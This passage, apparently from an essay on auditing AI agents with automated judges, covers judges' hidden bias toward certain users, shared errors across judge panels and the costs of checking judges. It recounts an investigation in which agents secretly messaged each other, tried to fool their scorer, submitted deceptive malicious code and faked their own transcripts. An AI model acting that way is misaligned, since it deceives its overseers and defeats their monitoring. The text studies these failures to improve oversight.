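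In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. They put the user's name and email address where Claude would see them in ordinary use. The identities were split equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers, and respond to potentially harmful requests.

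For the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude was 5 percentage points less confident and 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

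The team then tried Askell's name on 24 models from six families. Of these, 21 or 22, depending on how the question was put, gave lower grades when the user was Askell than when it was an ordinary user. About half of the drops were statistically significant, and no model gave significantly higher grades. A panel of judges from several companies would therefore have tended to shift in the same direction, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation. The models' reasoning would rarely have revealed the shift either. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned who the user was in 64% of its reasoning records, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%.

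An organisation can easily reduce this problem by giving the judge the same neutral identity during validation and the real work. Protecting the model under test is harder, because it may have good reason to infer that a safety researcher is asking.

Shared mistakes greatly affect how well a panel of judges performs. The table shows three judges, each with the sensitivity and specificity used above. In the "half shared" column, one failure in ten is of a kind that no judge can recognise, and the judges' other misses are independent.

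| How the panel decides | Failures missed, independent errors | Failures missed, half shared | False alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Two of three must flag | 10% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Any one can flag | 0.8% | 10% | 14% |

If three automated judges each miss one failure in five and their errors are independent, the panel catches nearly every failure when a flag from any one judge is enough. If all three share half of those misses, the panel still misses about one failure in ten, and adding a fourth or fifth judge would hardly change that.

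### Judges that are too weak, or that nobody listens to

An automated judge has to understand what it is evaluating. When Pombal and colleagues asked models whether code would pass its tests, GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, while the small Gemma 3 4B was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Outside evaluators will often face a smaller version of this problem, because the strongest model available to them may be weaker than the unreleased model they are testing. The developer could give them access to a stronger judge, but it would come from the same family as the model under test.

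A capable judge can be useless if nobody sees its observations. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations, all of which had passed the automated check meant to catch failures.

The judge did flag suspected bugs in 125 of a larger set of 220 conversations. Of its notes on these bugs, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the step where the customer confirms an order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The scores had no effect anyway, because nobody had connected them to the pass-or-fail check, which mainly caught crashes.

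No formula could have corrected the result, because the correction divides zero by zero when sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1. The study covered one small company's product, and the company's own staff ran it, but the auditing agent failed in much the same way when it detected sabotage in transcripts and then left it out of its reports. Experts should therefore compare their labels with what reaches a decision-maker, as well as with the judge's notes.

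Zhang and colleagues also found that the check did worst on problems spread across a conversation. The judge can detect a reply in the wrong language from a single message, but to detect that an agent has confirmed the wrong order, it has to compare the order with what the customer agreed to several messages earlier. Frontier agents work for thousands of steps, so their misbehaviour is more likely to be spread out in this way.

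### Experts who disagree

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth. In the work on AI news answers, two experts agreed closely about what type of source an answer cited, but less about politics. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way a biased answer leaned. The second figure is just below the minimum of 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues had set. If the experts differ for deep reasons, a larger group votes on the label, but the label it chooses may still be wrong.

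When failures are rare, small errors by experts can make an accurate automated judge look much worse than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts are bad, and the experts flag all 50 but also wrongly flag 2% of the clean ones, for a total of 69. A perfect judge would flag only the 50 bad transcripts, so compared with the experts' labels it would appear to miss 28% of the failures. Engineers who adjusted the judge to match the experts would make it less accurate.

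Two experts labelling separately will catch many of these errors, though it doubles the cost. Where they keep disagreeing, the definition of misbehaviour probably needs revising, and a more accurate judge wouldn't help.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much evaluators may have to rely on judges whose error rates they don't know. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart during a hacking test. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that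 would score them.

Many of the 1,300 or so transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, read them instead. They searched the full set 12 times, each time for a different behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages, and rated what they found from 1 to 5. More Sol agents then studied the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others.

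They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the messages and parts of the transcripts, but Sol had usually chosen those parts. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis for some of the searches.

To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the moment each was written. It found the exact action for 93 of them. The investigators' reconstructed times for 20 actions were also within a few minutes of the true times, which OpenAI supplied. These checks support the count of agents and the order of events, but they don't measure how often Sol missed bad behaviour.

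Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. Sol's early search for deception missed this completely. A later search for tampering found 96 transcripts with faked entries, about 7% of the total, but missed others, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. METR thinks the faking was often too complex for Sol to follow. If the later search caught 80% of cases and raised no false alarms, the true number would be 120, but nobody knows what share it actually caught.

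The searches also produced false alarms. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. The estimates also depended on the definitions used. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%.

Sol also tended to see events from the attackers' side. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face, with a description that made it look harmless. The Sol agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the episode, it showed the same bias. It suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

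METR says the investigation was "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on Sol, and the rest on an unreleased research model. Sol had therefore cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was out of bounds, and reading about such cooperation might have made it more inclined to cover for them. The investigators noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have noticed any.

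The findings that something happened are more reliable than the findings that something didn't. A person can confirm a faked command by looking at it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans depends on whether Sol recognised such attempts when it read them, and according to the report, stronger examples may exist. METR also thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but no human team could have done the work in six days.

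### What the remedies cost

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 transcripts and an expert needs 15 minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 2,500 hours. The table gives rough estimates of the time needed to use the judge from the worked example and check it properly. The 15 minutes per transcript and the four hours to write and check each planted case are guesses.

| Task | Expert work | Hours |
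|---|---|---|
| Read what the judge flags | 1,000 transcripts | 250 |
| Random review | 300 transcripts, by two experts each | 150 |
| Planted cases | 100 transcripts with known failures | 400, mostly once |
| Judges from three developers | Up to 1,000 more flags to read | 0 to 250 |
| Published error rates | Writing up the results | A few |

Without the extra judges, this takes about 800 hours the first time and 400 once the planted cases exist, which saves about two-thirds of the expert time at first and more than four-fifths later. The first audit is quicker than reading every transcript only if there are more than about 2,400 transcripts, and later audits only if there are more than about 670.

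These savings would make the automated part of the work about three times faster at first and six times faster later, instead of the ten times assumed in several rows of the earlier staffing table. If that part is 80% of the job, the 31 people needed in the starting case would fall to about 14 and then to 10, compared with nine in the table. Checking the judge therefore uses up only a little of the saving in the long run.

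Random review is the hardest remedy to replace, because it can turn up failures that nobody thought to look for. If experts read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged transcripts are bad. That limit is useful for 10,000 transcripts but not for the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would require reading three million transcripts, which would take about 25 working years at a minute each.

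Long transcripts cause the same difficulty. At a million tokens each, 300 of the Hugging Face transcripts would take one person 15,000 hours to read. Experts can check passages instead, but they will miss misbehaviour that is recognisable only from the whole transcript.

Planted failures help when random review finds too few real ones, much as planted cases do in proficiency tests for people. The 20 failures in the random sample put the judge's sensitivity between 58% and 92%, while 100 planted failures narrow the range to between 71% and 87%. Finding 100 real failures at random would take 1,500 labels in this example, or 100,000 if one transcript in a thousand were bad. But people plant the failures they can imagine, and those may be easier to spot than real ones. An organisation should therefore treat the result as the judge's best case, and add every real failure the judge misses to the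 planted set.

A panel of three judges from different developers needs little expert time if two must agree to flag a case, because people then have fewer false alarms to read. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including good judges mattered more than including many families. Access is a bigger obstacle than expert time. To get a second opinion from Claude on the Hugging Face transcripts, OpenAI would have had to share its model's private reasoning with a competitor's model. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines would avoid this, though it would probably be a weaker judge.

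Publishing error rates takes almost no extra work once someone has measured them, and it lets outsiders redo the correction. A useful report would give the sensitivity and specificity for each model and each kind of misbehaviour, along with the number of labels each rate is based on. The test cases should stay secret. Goldfarb and colleagues publish their standards but not their test sets, so that developers can't tune their models to the questions. Evaluators also need to measure the rates again for every new model, which means repeating the 150 hours of random review.
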